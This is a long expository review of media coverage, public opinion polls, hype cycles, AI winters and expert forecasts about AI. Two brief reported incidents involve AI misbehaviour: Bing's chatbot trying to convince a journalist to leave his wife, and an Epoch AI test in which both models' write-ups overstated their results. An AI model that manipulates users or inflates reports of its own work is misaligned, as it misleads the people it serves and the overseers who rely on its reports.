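Most people outside government and the AI industry learn about AI from news stories and films, from using chatbots, and from what happens at work. Few of them will read an official review of AI risks.

### What newspapers wrote before ChatGPT

Three leading American newspapers were mostly cautious about AI in the year before ChatGPT, although critics often blame journalists for AI hype. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, collected 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, such as whether it focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks. Grandiose expectations counted as hype, and statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations counted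 as disappointment.

Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment. Disappointment was considerably more common than hype, and some journalists devoted whole articles to it, whereas hype was usually limited to a sentence or two from someone in the industry. More than half the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, but only five mentioned a fear of mass job losses.

On 29 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, The Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality", in which researchers said it was time to reset expectations. The article may have described the systems of the day fairly, but nine in ten of the 208 articles focused on the present. Vicsek and colleagues point out that readers who mostly hear about today's limits may assume that AI will stay much as it is.

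The overall tone depended heavily on one newspaper. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the 208 articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. But 100 of the articles came from The Wall Street Journal, which writes largely for business readers. In the other two papers combined, costs outweighed benefits in 46% of articles, and benefits outweighed costs in 34%.

Tone also varied with whom the journalist cited:

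| Sources cited in the article | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 21% | 71% |
| People with a stake and others | 32% | 46% |
| Nobody with a stake | 71% | 12% |

People with a stake included university researchers describing their own systems. An article's subject may explain both its sources and its tone, so the pattern doesn't prove that such sources sway journalists. For example, a reporter covering a product launch will call the company, while one investigating a biased system will call its critics. Some journalists also stressed drawbacks even when they cited only people with a stake. They did so in 38% of such articles in The New York Times, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

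### Four kinds of story about ChatGPT

Press coverage of AI surged after ChatGPT appeared. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) identifies four kinds of story in 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, the websites of six chatbots, and public statements by 17 technology figures, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

One kind of story presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. OpenAI invited users on its page to "Ask me anything", although the first ChatGPT predicted likely words and could not look anything up. Bareis calls this "strategic ignorance", because companies and well-known technologists did too little to explain the limits. A second kind of story focused on uncanny behavior. The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to convince him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife.

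Journalists also described a battle between technology giants. The newspaper's writers used the language of war and racing more than the companies' executives did. Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

The remaining stories treated AI as humanity's salvation or its end. They drew on two open letters from 2023. One asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and the other ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis thinks the letters distracted people from existing problems, such as misinformation and the concentration of AI in a few companies.

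Bareis gives vivid examples but doesn't count how many articles told each kind of story, so the results can't show how much coverage had changed since the cautious year before. Bareis also treats hype as exaggerated by definition, but it is hard to dismiss all of the alarm as salesmanship. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both letters, was an academic who wasn't selling a chatbot. The claim that everything a chatbot writes is fiction also fits poorly with later models' ability to find real flaws in software.

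### Why frightening stories spread

Stories of disaster may have an advantage over hopeful ones. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) recalls that during a high school visit in 2017, a student of about 16 asked him whether he had seen *WALL-E*, an animated film about a future run by robots. The student expected machines to do everything soon and leave him without a job.

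Audétat explains such fears through a market for attention. People can take in only so much each day, while the supply of things to read and watch keeps growing. Researchers and companies that want support have to compete for attention, and they do better with a dramatic story than with a careful list of results. Around the turn of the century they told optimistic stories, such as ones about curing cancer or slowing ageing. Audétat thinks these eventually became too optimistic to believe, and that stories of upheaval then seemed more exciting and more credible.

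His main example is a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They assessed 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. The Huffington Post turned this estimate of what machines might be able to take over into the headline "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". Other forecasters followed with larger numbers, and some people said 99% of jobs would disappear. When Pew published experts' more balanced views in 2014, hardly anyone in the media noticed. In 2018 a report from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put the share of American jobs at risk at 9%.

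This example doesn't show that fear made the story spread, because the study also had a single memorable number and Pew's did not. The claim "AI will create 47% more jobs" might have spread just as far. Audétat also says the excitement ended almost overnight in March 2018, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal broke. But in the three American newspapers, the number of articles about AI kept rising until 2019.

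Audétat is more convincing when noting that technology companies produced much of the frightening material, which can attract investors as easily as it scares students.

### Films, chatbots and work

The three newspapers had almost stopped mentioning mass unemployment by 2021–22, but it was the most common fear about AI a few years later. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the first Public Record, a survey series run by Anthropic (2026). Of these, 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss, and 56% were at least somewhat worried that people would come to depend on AI to think for them.

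The fear of dependence on AI mostly doesn't come from people's own experience of it. About a fifth of those who worried about dependence said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Many of those who worry may be thinking of others, especially children. A teacher who answered a Pew survey wrote that AI was slowly taking over curiosity, creativity and other human traits that children need to develop.

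Films gave people a picture of AI long before they could use it. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that a notable share of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew asked them to describe AI's risks in their own words. She could not recall a film that portrayed smartphones as sinister. Americans also received the internet more warmly than AI, and in a 1999 poll, 62% said they liked having access to so much information. Still, someone who mentions *The Terminator* may be using it as shorthand for a worry that came from elsewhere.

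People who use AI a lot tend to fear it less. In the Public Record, 54% of those who used it at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never did. Using AI may reassure people by revealing its limits or by making them better at their jobs. Worried people probably also avoid it. The 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were more often young, male and keen on new technology, so they may have been less worried to begin with.

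What chatbots write about AI might also influence people. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, 2025) compared the answers of seven language models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, to a questionnaire about AGI with those of three groups of people. The models' answers were more positive. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reported the finding on 28 September 2026 and relayed the concern that constant contact with such views could subtly shift public opinion.

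The headline was out of date because GPT-4 and Bard were chatbots from 2023, and most readers were using much newer assistants. Developers can also change a model's answers with further training, so the result may not hold for its successors. A gap between chatbots' answers and people's opinions also doesn't show that chatbots change anyone's mind. To test that, an experiment would have to ask people for their views before and after they talked to one.

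People may encounter AI at work whether they want to or not. Wiblin pointed out to Yam that someone who disliked smartphones could choose not to buy one, but an employee can't opt out of being replaced. Worry about job loss rises with education. In the Public Record, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more worried than those who had not gone beyond high school. Their work overlaps more with what companies ask AI to do, which may explain the difference.

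### Expecting, wanting and fearing progress

A newspaper that reports the public is "wary" of AI may mean that people doubt AI will improve quickly, would rather it didn't, or fear what will happen if it does. Pollsters ask about all three, and the answers often conflict.

Many Americans expect a lot from AI. Pew found that 36% thought people were making AI a smaller deal than it really was, while 21% thought they were making it a bigger deal. In Anthropic's August survey, 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

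But far fewer seem to want AI to advance as fast as it has. In a September 2026 survey of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These answers don't show how capable respondents expect AI to be in five years, since someone who answers "too fast" may expect much more of it than someone who answers "too slow".

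CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Even slowing it may not be a priority. When the Public Record asked people to pick the three measures that would do most to make AI benefit humanity, 27% included slowing development for safety, while 47% included making companies legally liable for harm. The Public Record survey took place almost a year before AP-NORC's, so opinion may have hardened since, but people also answer differently when slowing AI has to compete with other measures.

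The same gap appears at work. Three-quarters of Americans in the Public Record thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI in that part of their own jobs. A company that mistook this reluctance for doubt about its product might try to win them over with better test results, which wouldn't address their objection.

Fear can accompany high or low expectations. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was worried because he thought self-driving trucks would work, and he could picture them running up and down the motorway day and night.

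People can also be hopeful and afraid at once. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the risks. These add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have agreed with both and can't be classed simply as optimists or pessimists.

### Where experts and the public disagree

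Expert surveys also need to ask about likelihood and value separately. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 short statements about AI's future, such as "AI promotes innovation" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, 77 of whom were based in Germany. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements, answering separately how likely each was to come true within ten years, how risky and how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

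The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100:

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

A likelihood rating of +25.2 means that the experts leaned somewhat towards "will happen", not that they saw a 25% chance. They also considered the developments slightly bad overall, so they weren't enthusiasts.

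On average, the public gave lower likelihoods than the experts, but they gave higher ones to statements that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. The experts gave higher likelihoods to AI improving health, becoming humorous and favouring certain groups of people. An adviser who concluded from the averages that the public underestimates AI would be wrong about the outcomes that frighten people most.

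Experts who expected more of AI also tended to view it more favorably, but among the public the two were almost unrelated. As with Anthropic's staff, either experience or selection could explain this.

The experts' average ratings also varied more from one statement to the next, which Brauner and colleagues take as a sign of a more nuanced view. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, because the averages of smaller groups vary more by chance. Each participant rated 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated any given statement, compared with about 230 members of the public.

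In Pew's surveys of more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were greatly concerned about job losses from AI. They also disagreed about the present, with nearly 80% of the experts but only 27% of US adults saying that Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more. The experts' own habits may have misled them, but they may also have been counting things that people don't recognise as AI, such as spam filters.

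### How public opinion affects companies and politicians

The public can influence AI companies by using their products. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, and rivals hurried to respond. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then working at Google, told The New York Times that the company could not just let Bing take over from Google's search engine. Users' curiosity, whatever they believed about AI's future, was enough to convince executives that there was a market. Investors could then treat that market as evidence for much larger promises.

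Public distrust also puts pressure on companies. In the Public Record, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. Anthropic had little reason to invent such an unflattering result, but it presented the findings alongside its own policy proposals, including compulsory independent safety tests. A company can therefore also use public distrust to argue for rules it already supports.

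Politicians respond to public alarm and sometimes add to it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the open letter's warning about extinction to the European Parliament. In May 2025 she said that AI might approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050 as people had once expected. Listeners could reasonably assume that she had inside information, although she may have been repeating what companies and scientists had told her. Bareis sees such speeches as proof of how powerful the doomsday story became. But when California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to make companies guard against catastrophic harm, technology companies lobbied against it and the governor vetoed it.

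By autumn 2026, data centres had become an issue in major races for the US midterm elections, and some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half gave the same priority to competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Yet few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so a politician who ignored their worries might not lose many votes to the other party.

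## How hype and counter-hype rise and fall

Journalists, investors and politicians often change their minds about AI at about the same time, because each group treats the others' reactions as evidence. Enthusiasm and disappointment can therefore both grow much faster than the technology changes. Machine translation went through both in little more than a decade.

### From a demonstration to a withdrawal

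On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program used a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and the researchers had chosen sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, was generalising from those few dozen sentences when he predicted that machines might be translating in several important fields within five years, perhaps three.

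A claim like this draws in people who had been waiting for someone else to take the risk. *Technological hype and disappointment* describes how hype can break such "waiting games". Research groups in several countries took up machine translation, which gave the claim more supporters but no new evidence. These newcomers needed the claim to be true, because a laboratory that has hired linguists on the strength of a forecast can't easily tell its sponsors that the forecast was rash.

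Sponsors also begin to ask for more. In 1954 a few good sentences had been enough, but ten years later American agencies wanted usable translations at a reasonable price. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to find out why progress was so slow. Its November 1966 report, *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years, more than it spent on translation in a year. The committee found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, and recommended developing tools to help human translators instead.

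The sponsors then withdrew. Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but in a later history, *Machine Translation*, gives a decade for most research funding. The technology had not met the sponsors' requirement, but it still had some use. The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission ran translation systems whose output was poor but quick, which was enough for many readers who only wanted to know what a Russian paper was about.

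Expectations can also collapse without a technical failure. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2022) reviews work by the innovation scholar Kornelia Konrad, who found that a rival technology or a change in financial markets can end a hype.

### The same steps for counter-hype

Counter-hype also has some basis in fact. ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", which was a reasonable forecast for the next few years. But the public and other scientists took this to mean that machine translation was hopeless. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in it was "almost shameful". Research revived in the 1980s and produced working systems, yet in 1996 many people were still stating as fact that machine translation had failed.

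Counter-hype follows the steps of hype fairly closely. A result disappoints, and people generalise from it to the whole field. Some of them come to depend on the negative claim, as promoters depend on the positive one, and they pay little attention when the technology improves.

Critics gain attention by deflating hype. Nieman Reports' *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents* argues that the technology criticism major outlets promote is often full of poor tactics and unexamined assumptions, which drown out more considered scepticism. Scholars of hype also have a stake in it. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, announces a grant for a conference on hype and jokes about the risk of becoming a "hype (wo)man" herself. This doesn't make the critics wrong, but a person known for saying that AI is overrated has something to lose by changing her mind, much as a founder does.

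In van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, people who accept a promoter's promise later demand results. Critics have an advantage because nobody expects them to produce the stagnation they predict, so false counter-hype tends to be forgotten without a visible failure. It may also look correct for a while because it can reduce funding for the work it criticizes. Useful machine translation did remain distant in the years after 1966, but researchers had also lost most of the funding they needed to bring it closer.

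### Critics who believe the brochure

Some critics overrate the technology they condemn. Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this "criti-hype". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes it as a kind of doomerism about technology and says Vice's own technology writers are often fond of it.

Suppose a company claims that its software can read employees' emotions from their faces, and a critic replies that employers will use the software to manipulate their staff. The critic has accepted the company's claim that the software works, so her readers have now heard it from two opposed sources. If the software can't read emotions, the harm is instead that employers will punish people based on meaningless scores.

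NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a related argument that Vinsel made in 2024. He complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect technologies that are hurting people now.

Vinsel is right that condemning a claim is no substitute for checking it. But a claim can be true even if its promoter benefits when critics repeat it. Anthropic's warning about Mythos, for example, was at least partly true. Researchers who waited for widespread use before studying a technology would also have very little time with AI, given how quickly ChatGPT spread.

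### Gartner's curve and its tests

The best-known picture of these ups and downs is the hype cycle, a graph of expectations over time that the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn drew in 1995. Publicity about a breakthrough, the "technology trigger", raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early users report problems and poor returns. They then rise along a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity" once it is in ordinary use.

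Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, tested the curve by following 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and electricity generation from gasified coal, they compared the reports with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the company to adopt a mathematical model for calculating a technology's position on the curve.

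In 2013, Van Lente and colleagues compared the hypes around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. The patterns varied widely, and a field's ability to survive disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels supported one another. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and got results that did not fit the company's reports.

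Counts of technologies give the hype cycle even less support. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that the median technology does not follow the curve, and that people think it does because of how they remember successful inventions. According to his firm's summary, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, the predictions held up "not that well". In August 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread adoption. It found that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come back.

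Hype cycles do sometimes occur. Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Shi and Herniman report that Alkemade and Suurs found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels.

Gartner's hype cycle rules out too little to be a law. Gartner says a technology often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle, while an interviewee in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* says 10 to 30. Both allow for technologies that never recover. The cryptocurrency critic David Gerard points to a category in Gartner's 2018 guide, "obsolete before plateau", for innovations that fail in the market or lose to a competitor. Because of this category, a technology that disappears is not evidence against the cycle.

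It is also unclear what the curve measures. Shi and Herniman note that researchers use "expectation" and "visibility" interchangeably for the vertical axis, although a scandal makes a technology more visible while lowering expectations. The curve can also differ between countries. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication* compared British, Danish and German writing about gene therapy in the early 1990s and found that over-optimism was stronger in some countries than in others.

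Even a recovery may reveal little about the technology. In *Mirage of maturity* (2026), Tomoya Akiyama and colleagues argue that people influencing one another can produce the whole curve, including the final rise, however mature the technology is. A manager who waits for the trough and then buys, expecting a recovery, would be relying on a pattern that most technologies don't follow.

### Two AI winters

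People in the field call the AI downturns of the mid-1970s and around 1990 "AI winters". British researchers associate the first with the mathematician James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science in Britain, asked him for a survey of AI to help it judge funding requests. Lighthill described himself as a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He accepted that work on automation and on the brain had some value, but thought the research meant to link them, especially on robots, had produced far less than its promoters had promised. He also thought methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively.

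The council published Lighthill's survey in 1973 with replies from specialists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Outside Britain, John McCarthy, a founder of the field, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many researchers but to no specific papers. He also thought Lighthill's categories left out AI's main subject, the study of intelligent behaviour. British funding nevertheless shrank to a few universities, until the Alvey programme reversed the policy in 1983.

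Lighthill was right about the methods of the time. He was an outsider with no stake in AI, which protected him from the field's optimism but also gave him little basis for judging which parts might improve.

American AI funding fell partly for a reason unrelated to what AI could do. From 1969, Congress required military research to have a direct military purpose, which made open-ended work harder to fund. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $15 million on speech recognition between 1971 and 1976. One resulting system, Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words and met most of the programme's targets, but the agency did not fund a successor.

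Hirsch-Kreinsen finds that this first winter hardly affected AI in Germany. Researchers there held their first organised AI meeting in February 1975, two years after Lighthill's report.

The second downturn followed the expert systems boom. From 1980 the American computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to work out which components each customer's order needed. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, XCON was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. XCON succeeded at a narrow task, but promoters generalised from it to medicine, law and finance. Russell and Norvig write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

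At a conference in 1984, the leading AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that disappointment would bring on an "AI winter", which is where the term comes from. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same programs. Symbolics, the best-known maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Expert systems were also hard to maintain because people had to keep thousands of rules up to date, but the makers of the specialised computers would have lost their market even if the programs had worked perfectly.

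AI research became quieter but continued. Hirsch-Kreinsen calls the following years in Germany a long consolidation, with fewer grand promises. Galanos objects to the word "winter" because AI is a bundle of techniques, some of which kept improving while others lost support, and because a seasonal metaphor implies that another winter must come. Galanos finds that hype moves from one social group to another, often under a new name, rather than simply fading.

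### From ChatGPT to the gloom of August 2024

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, opinion has swung much faster than in those decades. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, are a steadier point of comparison. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time.

| Model | Released | Task length | What people were saying at about that time |
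|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | AI is about to transform everything |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | The excitement is over (August) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | Progress has hit a wall (November) |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1½ hours | AI mostly produces "slop" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2¼ hours | GPT-5 is a let-down |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Nearly 5 hours | AI is a bubble |

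These estimates have wide margins of error, and a model that can do a five-hour programming task may still fail at a short office task. But the estimates show no decline that matches the changes in mood.

Some of the early enthusiasm was exaggerated. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. The researcher Eric Martínez later found that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it, and that a fairer comparison put the model below the 69th percentile. That was still far better than the previous model, which had scored near the bottom.

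By August 2024 many commentators thought the excitement was over. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, thought the fall would be painful but not a bad thing. EM360Tech noted that the share of American companies using AI to produce goods or services had fallen from 5.4% to 4.8%, and concluded that the hype was fading. Meadway (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Actually That Amazing*, cited the $800 billion in value that the seven biggest US technology companies had lost at the start of the month. On 21 August, BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that Gartner had placed generative AI on its way into the trough.

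This evidence was about prices, adoption and mood, and included no test of what the models could do. Meadway himself attributed the fall in shares partly to fear of a recession, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies had recovered its August losses by the day his article appeared. Ten days later, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous November. The drop in adoption that EM360Tech noted soon reversed, and the government's figure had risen to nearly 10% a year later.

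A more modest prediction from that season has held up better. An article from The Conversation (2024) said the AI revolution would "look more like an evolution", with use growing gradually. In the summer of 2026, more than half of the US workers surveyed by Lazer and colleagues still did not use AI regularly.

### The wall and GPT-5

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller improvements from making their models larger. The Information's example was an OpenAI model code-named Orion. Commentators began to say that AI had hit a wall, and Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

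The reports were largely right that making models larger was helping less. When OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many users found it only slightly better than its predecessors. But the companies had also begun training models to reason at length before answering. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark on which no earlier model had exceeded 2%. People who had concluded from the reports that AI as a whole was slowing down were proved wrong within six weeks. OpenAI's figure was also flattering, since the version of o3 it released in April solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

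OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had compared it to an expert with a PhD. A fault on the first day sent many questions to a weaker version, some users demanded the old model back, and critics took the launch as proof that progress had stalled. Part of the disappointment came from the name, which suggested a big advance on GPT-4. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, so the improvement over the previous model looked small. Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and found a leap in benchmark scores similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Three weeks before the launch, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

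Users who thought that GPT-5 answered everyday questions no better than older models may have been right. Those models already answered many such questions well, so users had little room to notice an improvement.

### The bubble debate and the results of 2026

The same month, a report from a group at MIT stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers turned this into "95% of AI projects fail". The group relied on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of public announcements, and it counted a project as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profits within about six months. Altman, himself a promoter of AI, also contributed to the counter-hype by telling reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about it. In October the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp fall in share prices had grown.

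People used the word "bubble" for at least two claims, that AI shares cost too much and that AI did not work. The evidence for the first was reasonable, and events in 2026 did not settle it. Later evidence has gone against the second. As late as 2025, Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as lacking technical feasibility, but results from 2026 have weakened that doubt. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been unsolved since 1991.

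Some enthusiasts also went beyond the evidence, saying that AI could already take over AI research. Epoch AI tested this claim in October by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results.

### One cycle or several

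AI does not seem to follow a single cycle. Capability, revenue and share prices have moved separately since 2022, and sometimes in opposite directions. On 27 January 2025, for example, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a one-day record, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a very good model that it said had been cheap to train. Investors feared that this advance would let AI developers use fewer chips.

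October 2026 was similar. The correction to OpenAI's revenue pulled down technology shares less than three weeks before the company published its proof. The wider economy changed more slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that year-over-year growth in output per hour was 2.1% in the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

The label an observer follows also affects which cycle they see. In 2025 Gartner put generative AI in the trough and AI agents at the peak, although most agents run on the same language models. Michalec describes how "smart cities" returned as "connected cities" and later as "digital twins", which helped promoters escape old criticisms and start another round of publicity. Someone who follows one label will see a rise and a fall, even though the underlying technology may be growing steadily.

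Broad promises also survive disappointment better than narrow ones. A company that promises a cure for one disease has little left to offer if the cure fails, whereas a disappointed believer in AI can turn to another model or another use. GPT-5 lowered expectations of one product but did little to weaken the belief that AI would keep improving. This resilience can keep a field going through a bad year that reveals little about its prospects, but it can also protect a belief from evidence that should weaken it.

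The separate cycles can still affect one another through funding. After the expert systems boom, companies that had lost faith in the products closed research groups too, and work on capability suffered for years. A long fall in AI share prices could have a similar effect today by making data centres harder to finance. Models would probably not be affected for a while, because companies would first finish the data centres they had already paid for.

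## How far forecasts differ by role

An executive who says AI will soon outperform humans and an economist who expects modest growth may be talking about different things rather than disagreeing. To find out how much role affects forecasts, researchers have to ask people in different roles the same precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this roughly once a month since June 2025 through its LEAP panel.

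### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three surveys. Of the 339 experts who answered at least one, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. The researchers weighted the public's answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, income and education. Even after weighting, these members of the public aren't typical in every way, because most had already put a lot of work into the institute's earlier studies.

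Each survey has five or six questions, with detailed rules for deciding the outcome. One question is what percentage of US working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Panellists give a middle estimate, a low figure they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts get about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that reward them for reporting what they believe. This incentive is probably weaker for questions about 2040, since the institute can't check those answers for many years.

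The experts who responded differed somewhat from those invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the experts' answers to correct for these differences, and the main results barely changed. But if the laboratory staff who expected the fastest progress were the least likely to answer, giving more weight to the staff who did answer would not make up for the missing views.

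### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Experts generally expected faster AI progress than the public did. The median expert thought that the best AI system would score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, while the median member of the public said 50%. For AI-assisted working hours, the figures were 18% and 10%. Across 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster progress, the public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% and faster progress in 21%.

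The groups' forecasts still overlapped a great deal. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, and faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. Superforecasters were not always the most cautious group. They expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, less than both the experts (20%) and the public (12%). But they expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, more than both the experts (25%) and the public (15%).

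### Four professions with similar forecasts

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that economists were unusually sceptical about AI or that staff of AI companies were unusually optimistic, despite their reputations. Comparing each pair of four professions on 68 forecasts gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 20. The comparisons are also not independent, because the same people gave the low, middle and high figures for each question, so 32 is not clearly more than chance would produce.

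Murphy and colleagues warn that small groups make differences harder to detect. By a rough calculation, with 70 people in each group, their test would detect a gap as large as the average one between experts and the public only about 37% of the time. But if every pair of professions differed that much, about 150 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant, and only 32 were. The professions therefore probably differ less from one another than experts do from the public. One pair, such as economists and industry staff, could still have a larger gap if most of the 32 differences were between them.

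Only 20 of the 76 "industry staff" worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result doesn't show that the people building the most advanced models think like economists. The very high expectations in Anthropic's survey of its own staff are a reason to doubt that they do.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Whatever their profession, experts disagreed widely with one another and were unsure of their own answers. A standard result in statistics separates the two:

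total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's central estimates

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, and each gives her estimate a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's own variance is 10² = 100. Both estimates are 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

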